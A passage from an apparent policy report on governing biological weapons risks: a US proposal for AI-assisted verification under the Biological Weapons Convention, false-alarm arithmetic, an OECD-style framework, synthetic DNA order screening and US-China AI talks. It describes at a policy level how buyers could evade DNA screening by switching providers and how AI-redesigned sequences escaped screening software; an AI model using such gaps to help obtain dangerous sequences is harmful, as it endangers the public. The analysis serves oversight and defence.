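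Trump gave few details. Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years, studied the recording for The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). The passage on biological weapons took up less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech. Zanders thinks Trump read the sentence on verification from a prepared text, which suggests that the wider administration had approved it. But neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. Zanders also reports an unconfirmed rumour that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had asked for the passage late in the drafting, which would help explain why no plan was published.

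American officials gave a fuller presentation in Geneva on 15 December, at a lunchtime event alongside the annual meeting of States Parties. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could:

- improve confidence-building measures and help governments to complete them;
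- flag research that might be a problem;
- monitor supply chains, detect a biological attack early and help to trace its source;
- improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

DiNanno said that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures". But when he discussed verification in his last paragraph, he called for new thinking and did not mention AI. Officials from the departments of War, Health and Energy then gave mostly introductory talks on uses of AI such as drug design and tracking pandemics. A representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how to prepare AI for verification, make sure it works and keep people's confidence in it. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided these questions.

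Richard Guthrie is less critical in CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). He reports that many aspects were unresolved but takes DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level political interest. Zanders could remember only three earlier times that an American official of that rank or higher had attended a BWC meeting.

Little seems to have come of the initiative since the speech. The United States did not submit a working paper on the system to the Working Group's December session, and Guthrie's reports on the February and August 2026 sessions mention no American proposal on AI. Accounts of the initiative published since the speech give no budget, operator or technical design. Given American delegates' positions on the scope and legal force of verification, the United States might like a system that works remotely and needs no new treaty,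 but American officials have not said this is their aim.

The White House also has fewer people to develop the idea. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), summarising a Washington Post article, reports that about 30 biosecurity specialists worked there at the end of the Biden administration. The current group is much smaller and includes a part-time RAND employee, two CIA employees and an Air Force physician. Other departments have more expertise, but nobody has announced which one is in charge.

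No other government is known to have responded formally to the AI proposal. Before the December session, American diplomats briefed several delegations, and one person who attended said the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but had no substance or concrete vision. Governments had little chance to reply in public at the annual meeting, because Russia's procedural objections reduced it to formalities and delegations had to submit their general statements in writing.

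### From data to an accusation

Since the United States has not described its system, outsiders have had to imagine one. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* gives one of the more detailed sketches. It relies on "off-site analysis", meaning that analysts would look for signs of a violation without entering a facility. They could draw on several kinds of data:

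- **Declarations.** AI could translate the annual confidence-building reports, put them in a common format and compare them with earlier years. But of the 113 reports counted in the Implementation Support Unit's 2025 annual report, governments restricted access to 74. A system that read only the public ones would have covered 39 of the 189 States Parties, or about one in five.
- **Publications, patents and budgets.** These can show that a laboratory has changed direction. They are plentiful for countries with open scientific communities and scarce for secret programmes.
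- **Trade and procurement records.** A sudden rise in purchases may deserve a question. Companies and customs authorities hold many of these records, however, and a vaccine plant may buy the same equipment as a weapons programme.
- **Genetic sequences.** These are most useful after an outbreak, when investigators want to know whether someone engineered the organism. Public databases contain only what scientists have chosen to deposit.
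- **Satellite images.** They show buildings and construction, and could help inspectors to plan a visit, but they can't show what people are doing inside a laboratory.

The VEREX experts had already considered declarations, publications and satellite imagery in 1993. AI would mainly let analysts review far more of this material, in more languages.

Suppose a public vaccine institute suddenly publishes much less while its purchases of laboratory equipment double. Software that has learned the institute's usual pattern flags the change. A human analyst then checks whether the records are correct and looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a new vaccine contract. If the analyst finds none, another State Party can ask the institute's government about the change.

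Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes sending the government a notice with the reasons for the concern and giving it a fixed period to reply in writing. If questions remained, the states would consult under Article V. If the cause were a shortage of staff or money, the right response would be assistance.

The process stops if the government says that the institute is doing confidential work on vaccines. Nobody could insist on a visit, and a complaint to the Security Council could be vetoed. The United Nations Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but nobody in this case has used such a weapon. Without something like the clarification procedure in the 2001 protocol, AI would mostly add unresolved suspicions.

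### The uses that SIPRI examined

*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a study for the peace research institute SIPRI, focuses mostly on more modest tasks. It examines seven uses of AI and distributed ledgers (shared records designed to reveal any later changes).

| Use | What the tool would do | Progress so far | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to monitor laboratories | Flag unusual use of samples, supplies or equipment | Drug manufacturers use similar tools, and laboratory software companies advertise them | It needs consistent digital records |
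| Ledgers for laboratory records | Timestamp transfers and stock checks | The US drug regulator has run supply-chain pilots | Many organisations must take part; Maersk and IBM closed a shipping ledger that too few had joined |
| AI to classify exports | Help decide whether an item needs a licence | A South Korean institute has a tool for nuclear goods, and Australia has a public assistant on defence export law | General chatbots often misread lists with many conditions and exceptions |
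| AI to simplify licensing | Find routine exports that qualify for a general licence | An option for states with electronic licensing | Data formats differ, and outsiders could feed the system misleading data |
| Ledgers for export documents | Show whether anyone has altered a buyer's certificate | Prototypes exist for chemical and nuclear controls | The original document may be false |
| AI for national reports | Extract information, find contradictions and write drafts | Not in use for the Convention | Officials may lose touch with data for which they are responsible |
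| Ledgers for national reports | Prove when a report existed and that nobody has changed it | Not in use for the Convention | It cannot show that a report is complete, and even dates and file names may be sensitive |

Most of these tools help a government supervise its own laboratories and exporters, so they depend on the government wanting to comply. An alert inside a national laboratory's database could expose a thief or a careless employee, but it would not reveal the government's own violations to other states unless the government shared it.

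The strongest case for using AI is probably to help states prepare their confidence-building reports. Between 2020 and mid-2025, 60 of the 189 States Parties submitted a report every year, 76 did so in some years, and 53 submitted none. Of those 53, 35 had submitted none since the system began in 1987. Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to a lack of staff, time and continuity, and less to political resistance. If they are right, AI software that prepares a first draft from existing records could lead states to submit more reports.

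However, the states that struggle to report may also lack the digital records and computing that such software needs. A representative of one State Party raised this inequality at a SIPRI workshop in November 2025. Smith and colleagues therefore want states to treat digital capacity as part of cooperation under Article X.

Smith and colleagues are much more doubtful about verification, where they consider the use of AI "largely conceptual". Scientific databases and social media are incomplete and easy to misread, and peaceful biology often looks the same as prohibited work. The Convention has no institution in which governments could examine or contest an AI system's findings. Smith and colleagues think AI could deepen disagreements between states unless they first agree on what data to use and how to test the model.

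### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system monitors 10,000 sites, five of which are violating the Convention, and that it flags 90% of the violating sites and 1% of the compliant ones. It would flag about 100 compliant sites and four or five violating ones.

On average the system would flag 4.5 of the five violators. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,995 honest sites. Only about 4% of its alarms would therefore be real. The general formula is:

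**Share of alarms that are real = (p × d) / [(p × d) + (1 − p) × f]**

Here *p* is the share of sites in violation, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. With the numbers above:

(0.0005 × 0.9) / [(0.0005 × 0.9) + (0.9995 × 0.01)] ≈ 0.043, or 4.3%

Catching more violators would hardly help. A system that caught all five would raise the share of alarms that were real to only 4.8%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one honest site in 100 to about one in 2,200.

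A second test can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose analysts apply one with the same accuracy to every site that the first test flagged. About four violators and one compliant site would remain flagged, so roughly 80% of the alarms would now be real. But the two tests together would miss 19% of violators, compared with 10% for the first test alone.

This improvement depends on the two tests making their mistakes independently. A second AI model that reads the same publications may misread the same pattern. If it wrongly confirmed half of the first system's false alarms, only about 7.5% of the remaining alarms would be real. A visit, if the government allowed one, would be a more independent check because inspectors could see things missing from the original data.

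The number of sites could also be much higher, judging by Mahley's 2001 estimate for the United States alone. If the system monitored 100,000 sites worldwide and the number in violation were still five, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. At the maximum rate of visits in the 2001 text, inspectors would need more than eight years to follow up every alarm.

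Nobody knows what the error rates would be. To measure how often AI detects violations, developers would need a good collection of known cases, but governments have confirmed few biological weapons programmes. The largest, the Soviet one, mostly predates digital laboratory records, so its traces would be a poor guide to those a modern programme would leave.

### Hiding from the system

The example assumes that violators leave the usual traces. A government that knew which sources the system uses could keep weapons work out of its reports and scientific journals, or place it inside a legitimate institute with otherwise normal records. If this reduced detection to 10%, the system would find an average of 0.5 violators among the original 10,000 sites and still produce about 100 false alarms.

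Treating missing reports as suspicious would not solve this. Many of the 53 states that have submitted no reports since 2020 probably lack the staff to write them, so the system would flag poor countries along with secretive ones. It would also flag open countries too often, because they supply most of the data. India has asked for verification that treats all States Parties equally, which a system with these biases would have trouble providing.

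A determined government could also add misleading information to the public record to make its own work look peaceful or to cast suspicion on a rival. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests random checks and "red-teaming", in which testers try to fool the system before an adversary does. These precautions would make deception harder, but analysts would still need a way to confirm that important documents were genuine.

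### A flag does not show purpose

The general-purpose criterion poses a more fundamental problem because it makes an activity's legality depend on its purpose. AI might detect that an institute has increased toxin production without showing whether the extra toxin was meant for hospitals or for a weapon.

Biodefence is harder still, because scientists studying how to protect people against an agent may do some of the same work as scientists who want to use it as a weapon. Contracts, interviews and access to the site could help investigators judge what the work was for. A model could help them sort through this evidence, but a probability score would not replace it. Even if a government gives a plausible peaceful explanation, other states will still have to decide whether they believe it.

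### Who would run it

An American system would probably be the quickest to build, but rivals would have good reasons not to trust it. Russia complained in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, and it would be very unlikely to accept an American model's assessment that they complied with the Convention. The United States would be just as wary of a Chinese model. If the system ran on a private company's servers, governments would also have to trust the company with their data.

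Even the choice of data would be political. CBW Events reports that in August 2026 Russia wanted any discussion of new confidence-building measures to include its earlier proposal on overseas military laboratories. Including data on these laboratories would bring more scrutiny to the countries that operate them, particularly the United States, while leaving it out would give Russia a reason to call the system biased.

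The Implementation Support Unit would be a more neutral host, but it is too small to build or supervise a complex model. States could instead share a set of data and let each government run its own analysis. If two governments reached different conclusions, they could at least check whether they had used different models or had interpreted the same result differently. Poorer states would need help to take part.

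Letting everyone inspect the model also creates a risk, because a violator can test its own activities against it and learn how to avoid an alarm. But if the model stays secret, honest governments cannot see why it has flagged them. Intelligence data poses a similar problem, since information that improves the analysis may be too sensitive to show to the accused state. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes publishing summaries of the results but not the code or models, which would leave a suspicious government with little to examine.

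### The case for a smaller system

Many of these objections are weaker against what supporters recommend. Georgetown Security Studies Review rejects using AI to judge compliance and proposes a one-year voluntary pilot. The pilot would use existing reports and public data, add a few machine-readable fields to the reporting forms, and pay for translation and small grants so that more countries could take part. The verification group that states may create in 2027 could host it.

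False alarms are also a much smaller problem when the tool looks for something common. If 20 out of 100 national reports contained a contradiction, a tool with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate would find 18 of them and raise about one false alarm, so around 96% of its warnings would be correct. An official could check each warning by opening the report. The same software could therefore be useful for sorting paperwork but poor at finding weapons programmes.

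AI could also help small countries prepare for consultations under Article V. A diplomat whose country has no large intelligence service could use it to gather a facility's published research, past declarations and public contracts before questioning another government. A mistake at this stage would be embarrassing but would do less damage than a public accusation based on a computer-generated score. Better-informed questions might also get more useful answers, although the other government could still refuse to give evidence.

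The pilot's proposed measures of success are the completeness of reports, the number of participating states, the clarifying exchanges that follow, and users' views on fairness and workload. These are sensible measures for a reporting tool, but none would show whether the system could detect a violation, so a successful pilot would not be evidence that AI can verify compliance with the Convention.

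Fluegel's political argument does not depend on the technology working especially well. After almost a quarter of a century, an American president has publicly supported verification, and other governments could use his words to press for practical measures. The danger is that governments use AI as a reason to postpone the harder negotiation over visits and investigations. The United States could reduce that danger by submitting a paper on who would run the system, what data it would use and how an accused state could respond. The December 2026 session is its last chance to submit one to the current Working Group.

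## What an OECD-style framework could offer

Amendments, protocols and Review Conference interpretations depend on broad agreement among the Convention's States Parties. Governments that want common standards sooner could work through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which mostly wealthy democracies coordinate economic and technical policy. It had 38 members in 2025, including the United States, Britain, Japan and most European Union countries. The OECD employs many analysts, but it has no inspectors who can demand entry to a laboratory.

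### How the OECD works without inspectors

The OECD's members sit on its Council, which can adopt legally binding Decisions and non-binding Recommendations. Governments that adhere to a Recommendation make a political commitment to do their utmost to carry it out. The Council acts by mutual agreement, so any member can block a text. A member that dislikes a text can instead abstain and let it apply only to the others. Russia, Iran and Cuba, whose objections have slowed the Biological Weapons Convention talks in Geneva, are not members.

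Many instruments are also open to non-members, which can adhere without joining the organisation.

Most of the work comes after adoption, when committees of officials agree on definitions and write guidance, governments answer questionnaires about what they have done, and the OECD's staff compare the answers and report to the Council. In some fields governments also review one another. Under the OECD's convention against bribing foreign officials, for example, examiners from two other countries visit the government under review, interview its prosecutors and help write a public report. The pressure to comply comes from embarrassment, which affects some governments more than others.

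### What earlier OECD systems achieved

The OECD Council adopted its Recommendation on AI in May 2019. It contains five broad principles, on matters such as safety and transparency, and five recommendations for national policy. By May 2024 it had 47 adherents, including the European Union and non-members such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. The clearest sign of its influence is that the EU's AI Act, a binding law, defines an "AI system" in nearly the same words as the OECD's revised 2023 definition. An OECD review also counted more than 900 AI policies in about 70 jurisdictions, but many governments would have written policies anyway.

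The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, went further in October 2023 with a code of conduct that came out of its Hiroshima process. In the code, the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to look for several dangers, including the chance that AI lowers the barriers to making biological weapons. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system in which companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them.

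The first 20 reports came from a mixed group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and telephone companies, but no major Chinese developer. The reports made it easier to compare companies' stated practices, but there was no earlier round to compare them with, so they are not evidence that the questionnaire made anyone more careful. A company can easily describe tests for biological risk that it already runs, or decline to take part if it runs none.

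The OECD's system for chemical safety data has a better record of changing behaviour because companies that follow it can avoid repeating tests for different countries. Before a company can sell a new pesticide or industrial chemical, governments usually require tests of its effects on health and the environment. A company selling in ten countries might once have had to repeat the same test for several of them. Under a 1981 Council Decision, if a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test guidelines and its rules on good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the data. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical.

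The system's inspectors work for national governments. Each country monitors its own laboratories, and teams from other countries periodically check how well it does so. Regulators had good reason to want laboratories inspected, because in the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large testing company, had fabricated safety results they had relied on.

Countries outside the OECD can join the system once they pass a review of their monitoring, and India, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore have done so. In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemical safety work, which centres on this system, saved governments and industry about €309 million a year. The OECD was assessing its own programme, but countries' willingness to undergo the reviews also suggests that joining is worthwhile. China has not joined, despite its huge chemical industry.

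### A design that nobody has formally proposed

No government appears to have asked the OECD for an instrument on AI and biological risk, and there is no public draft. Several people have asked for something similar. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reports that Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins wanted leading countries to set up their own systems and ultimately aim for "international harmonization". Ouagrham-Gormley, a more cautious scholar in the same article, wanted a better understanding of what biological models can do before anyone regulates them. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, calls for a new governance framework that would include more than governments. NTI convened international experts in 2025 to discuss DNA screening and safeguards for biological AI, but as a non-governmental organisation it cannot commit any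 state.

An OECD framework could borrow much from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk, one of which is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

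For each model, a signatory to the code sets levels of risk in advance, tests the model against them, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. It normally has to use outside evaluators as well as its own staff. It sends a detailed report to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The signatory must also protect the model's weights and report serious incidents. It has five days to report a theft of the weights, and ten days to report an incident in which the model may have contributed to a death. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

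The code barely covers biological design tools. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model usually produces language, images or video, whereas a genome model produces DNA sequences. Evo 2, one of the models used to design the phages, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a fifth of the threshold for the code's safety chapter. It would have been far above the lower threshold that President Biden's order set for biological models.

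An OECD framework could adapt the code's duties for a wider group of countries and add the tools the code lacks. It would need at least the following parts.

**Shared risk levels.** Signatories of the EU code define their own risk levels, so two companies can use the same label for different dangers. Governments could agree on a common scale and attach duties to each level. Chan and colleagues argue for tying developers' duties to the capabilities of their systems in this way. Governments might still disagree about where a given model belongs, but a common scale would let them see that they disagreed.

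An OECD-style framework could set minimum tests for AI models. OECD guidelines for chemicals specify how to run a test and record the result. A guideline for AI could specify whether to remove the model's safeguards, which tools the model can use and whom to compare its users with. Since chemical guidelines can take years to agree, the OECD could standardise only the method and leave national testers to replace the questions often. Replacing them often would also keep the questions out of training data.

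As they could under a protocol, governments could share a model's risk level widely and restrict the detailed results to a few people. The OECD has long handled confidential business data, but these results would need tighter rules than a company's sales figures.

**Incident reports.** The OECD published a common format for AI incidents in 2025. A version for biological incidents would need a few more fields, such as whether anyone obtained materials. It would also need a way to reach the police in another country.

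**Rules for design tools.** Chan and colleagues report that the survey of 1,107 biological tools found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could obtain it. Almost as many tools appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Governments fund much of the academic work, so they could make a risk assessment a condition of grants. Covering private developers would require a separate law.

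No part of the framework is technically difficult to write. Giving developers a reason to join is harder, and the synthetic DNA trade is a more promising place to start than AI models.

### How sellers check orders for DNA

To turn a design into a molecule, most laboratories order the DNA from specialised companies, though some now print it on their own benchtop machines. These companies can therefore stop a dangerous order, whatever software produced the design.

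A company that sells synthetic DNA can check both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with sequences of concern, which are genetic sequences linked to dangerous organisms and toxins, and staff find out who is buying and why. Neither check is enough alone, because a vaccine laboratory may need a sequence that an unknown buyer with no laboratory should not have.

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent American, British, international and industry rules and finds that they agree on five points. Providers should check every order, and check those with sequences of concern more closely. They should verify every customer's identity. For orders with sequences of concern, they should also establish that both the customer and the intended use are legitimate. Finally, they should consider where the DNA may go next, since the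 buyer may be a reseller.

Gene synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s, and the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, the first globally negotiated standard with requirements for screening, but no country has to adopt it. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that how closely an order is scrutinized can depend more on where the customer places it than on its risk.

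Screening coverage appears to be poor. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) cites a survey that found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 known providers. Some of the rest may screen without advertising it, and large companies handle more orders than small ones, so the share of orders that go unscreened is probably well below 90%. But someone trying to avoid screening needs only one provider that doesn't screen. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the providers they used.

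### The new American rules and the European plan

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes part of this voluntary system a condition of federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

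Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA sequence) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop synthesis machines must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

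*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes an earlier American government plan, from 2024, that would have lowered the limit from 200 nucleotides to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025, President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the plan, but they took 15 months longer. The stricter limit will therefore take effect about a year later than first planned, though it will be backed by outside testing and real penalties.

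*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes some experts who welcome the new US rules on synthetic DNA but still have concerns. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money for its new duties. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about orders below the 50-nucleotide limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy does not cover machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without having it made from scratch.

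The largest gap in the new policy is that it does not cover buyers without federal funding. An estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens has no such funding, according to *A risk-based framework*. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA companies, signed an open letter calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

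The European Commission proposed a broader law in December 2025. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. They also found no screening policy in China or India, although the large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen.

| Place | Status in November 2026 | Whom the rules cover | Consequence of breaking them |
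|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In force by stages until October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science money, and their suppliers | Loss of federal funding |
| European Union | Proposed law | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | All users and providers | None, because the guidance is voluntary |
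| New Zealand | Bill stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms | Providers and benchtop equipment | Offences under the proposed law |
| China | No national policy, according to Mehta and Hopkins | Companies that choose to screen | No legal penalty specific to screening |

### An order refused in one country and placed in another

Suppose a man in the United States says that he runs a small research company and orders a sequence of concern from an American supplier. The supplier's software flags the order. Staff ask for evidence of a laboratory and a purpose. He has neither, so they refuse the order. If the supplier is certified, the FBI receives a report.

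The man then places the same order with a company in a country that does not require screening. He has no federal grant, so the new American policy does not stop him from buying there. The second company does not know about the refusal. If it doesn't check the sequence, it doesn't know what it is making either. His credit card works, so the company accepts him as a new customer and ships the DNA. American agents may reach him first, but only if they act on the report before the parcel arrives.

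If an OECD framework set common minimum checks, the second company would also flag the order. The framework could include a common warning system, so that the FBI could tell a contact office in the second country that somebody had tried to buy a sensitive sequence without a credible reason. That office could then alert local suppliers. If adhering countries allowed only screened imports, a company that skipped the checks would lose customers in all of them.

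A rough calculation shows how much the warning could add. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80% of providers to screen, and 90% of providers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Suppose that 80% screen and that 90% of those catch the order, so 72% of all providers would refuse it. A man who tried five providers at random, with no communication between them, would have this chance of finding at least one that accepts:

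**1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 0.81, or 81%**

If the first refusal always led to a warning that stopped him elsewhere, his chance of success would fall from 81% to 28%, the chance that his first provider accepts. Real warnings would be slower and less reliable, and he might change his name. Real customers also do not choose providers at random, so 81% could be too low for someone who knew which companies were careless. But the gap between the two figures shows why good screening at many separate companies can still fail as a system.

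The warning system would also harm some legitimate customers. If one company mistakenly flagged a scientist because she had an unusual employer or an incomplete form, every other supplier could treat her as suspect too. She would need a way to see why she was flagged and correct the mistake. Suppliers would want legal protection before sharing a customer's details.

Common rules would not solve every problem. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation without a laboratory ordered parts of a historic pandemic virus from 38 providers. Of these, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry consortium, so membership in a group with a common protocol was not enough to prevent the shipments. The test supports comparing orders across companies, but Zakaria and colleagues consider the methods for doing that immature.

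AI also makes screening software go out of date. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes computer tests that researchers reported in October 2025, in which some sequences redesigned by AI escaped screening. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies had issued fixes before the study appeared. But Zakaria and colleagues report that the updated programs performed unevenly in later tests. A certificate would therefore have to expire or depend on regular retesting.

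The chemical precedent fits best here. A German supplier may soon need NIST-verified software to sell to American universities, and will also face audits under the EU law. If the two authorities agreed on the tests, one verification could satisfy both, and a supplier in India or Brazil could qualify through a recognised tester at home. Compliance would then bring companies savings as well as costs. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States makes 30% to 40% of world purchases, and suggest that American requirements could plausibly reach about half of global orders. The second figure assumes that the requirements cover the whole American market, so a policy limited to federally funded buyers would reach fewer orders.

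### Who would stay outside

China is not a member of the OECD, and in 2022 the OECD ended Russia's application to join after the invasion of Ukraine. An AI framework without China would not cover many leading open models, which anyone in a member country could still download. Adherence by Brazil or Singapore would not make up for this serious limitation.

OECD texts can nevertheless win support outside the OECD. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed AI principles taken from the OECD's. Those principles were general, so endorsing them committed the two countries to very little. Chinese companies have a more practical reason to cooperate on screening, because BGI and its competitors want foreign customers. Mehta and Hopkins see market access as a way around the mistrust that makes it hard for American and Chinese authorities to share information. It would encourage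 Chinese suppliers to screen, but getting a warning about a refused customer from Washington to Beijing would still require a negotiated arrangement.

The framework would also do little to stop a government that wanted biological weapons, since a state can make its own DNA or order it through a respectable institute. *Position* argues that safeguards designed mainly against private groups, including DNA screening, are largely obsolete against a sophisticated state that uses AI.

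Poorer countries may instead object that they would be adopting rules drafted by richer countries, and paying for software and staff to keep access to markets. Those already unhappy about export controls could see certified suppliers as another barrier. Zakaria and colleagues warn that if standards assume the newest methods from the start, providers that lack the capacity to use them may give up altogether. They recommend gradual steps, beginning with a basic sequence check, simple identity checks and a named person to handle suspicious orders.

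The cost need not be high. *Closing the implementation gap* describes free, open-source software from the Swiss-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. The commentary in Hindustan Times argues that India could maintain such systems as an affordable service for laboratories across the Global South, and notes that Indian drug companies are used to foreign inspections. India's experience with chemical data supports this argument, since its laboratories gained access to other markets by accepting OECD standards and reviews. But India joined that system decades after other countries had written its rules. A fairer process would let non-members help draft the biological rules, even if they could not vote in the Council.

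### Promises, selective reports and public scores

A Recommendation has no penalties, so its effect depends on what governments do at home. It could make the American and European rules compatible, but governments would still have to pass any laws themselves. New Zealand's stalled bill shows that an unrelated dispute can hold up even a popular measure, and a future president could reverse the American policy because it is an executive decision.

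Governments could instead choose a binding Decision, as they did for chemical data. This would suit mutual acceptance of screening tests, which involves clear methods and products. A Decision on AI models would be premature while experts still disagree about how to measure uplift, and members would be more likely to abstain.

Companies' control over their own reports is a more awkward problem, because the Hiroshima questionnaire lets a developer describe its strongest practices and omit its failures. A better questionnaire would contain the same narrow questions for every company: whether it tested a model for biological risk before release, whether outsiders took part, whether testers removed the safeguards, and what result would have stopped the release. False answers would then be easier to identify, especially if governments could compare them with results from their own testing institutes.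 Readers could at least see which developers had refused to answer.

Publishing everything would be a mistake in DNA screening, however. Monrad and colleagues want to preserve enough uncertainty that a criminal cannot easily tell which provider might accept an order, and a public league table would remove that uncertainty. Yet customers and foreign regulators need to know which companies meet the standard, and any public list of certified suppliers also reveals which ones have not proved that they meet it. The better compromise is probably to publish which suppliers have passed, keep the scores and methods confidential, and rely on national law to stop buyers in member countries from using suppliers that have not passed.

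## What agreements between two states or a small group could offer

An OECD framework would not provide a channel for Washington to warn Beijing about a refused DNA order, so the two governments would have to arrange one themselves. A bilateral agreement is in some ways easier to reach than one among many states, because only the two governments have to consent. They can negotiate in private, avoid ratification by making political promises instead of legal ones, and start as soon as both are ready.

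Agreements between a few states can be made very quickly. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and he invited the Soviet Union to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. No parliament had to approve these steps, but the two leaders had no agreed way to check each other's compliance, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all of its promises.

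A small agreement lets governments share warnings more privately. This matters more in biology than in most subjects because a useful warning can contain a dangerous detail, and a government will be more careful about what it tells nearly 190 delegations than what it tells one. Negotiators can also limit a small agreement to the countries whose companies build the most capable models. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of these companies, but not the university groups in dozens of other countries that publish biological design tools.

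States can commit themselves to very different degrees. The table starts with the lightest commitment.

| Instrument | What each government promises | What it has to reveal | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact channel | To send certain warnings and answer the other side's | The basic facts of an incident | The US–Soviet hotline of 1963 |
| Joint statement | To keep to a stated position | Almost nothing | The 2024 US–China statement on nuclear weapons |
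| Shared tests | To test AI models by a common method and compare results | Its methods and some results | British and American tests of two AI models in 2024 |
| Reciprocal rules | To put similar duties on its own developers or exporters | Its laws and how it applies them | The Australia Group's export controls |
| Reciprocal checks | To admit the other side's experts | Sites, staff and records | The 1992 agreement on biological sites |

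### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to set up a contact channel and made shared political commitments, but have gone no further. President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides published no joint statement or date for another round.

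The most concrete result of that period came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of them, since neither government was known to be planning anything else, and neither could verify that the other was keeping it. It does show that the two rivals can jointly rule out a danger if the promise is narrow enough.

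A biological equivalent would need a different subject, because both states have already promised under the Convention not to have biological weapons. They could instead make commitments about private users. For example, each could agree to require AI developers on its territory to prevent their models from giving serious help with such weapons.

Under President Trump, trade negotiators have handled most of the talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the September discussions were part of consultations on economic and trade issues. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House gave similar accounts, although the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super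 intelligence".

Neither side has published much about how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The White House document also does not name the offices that would run it, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

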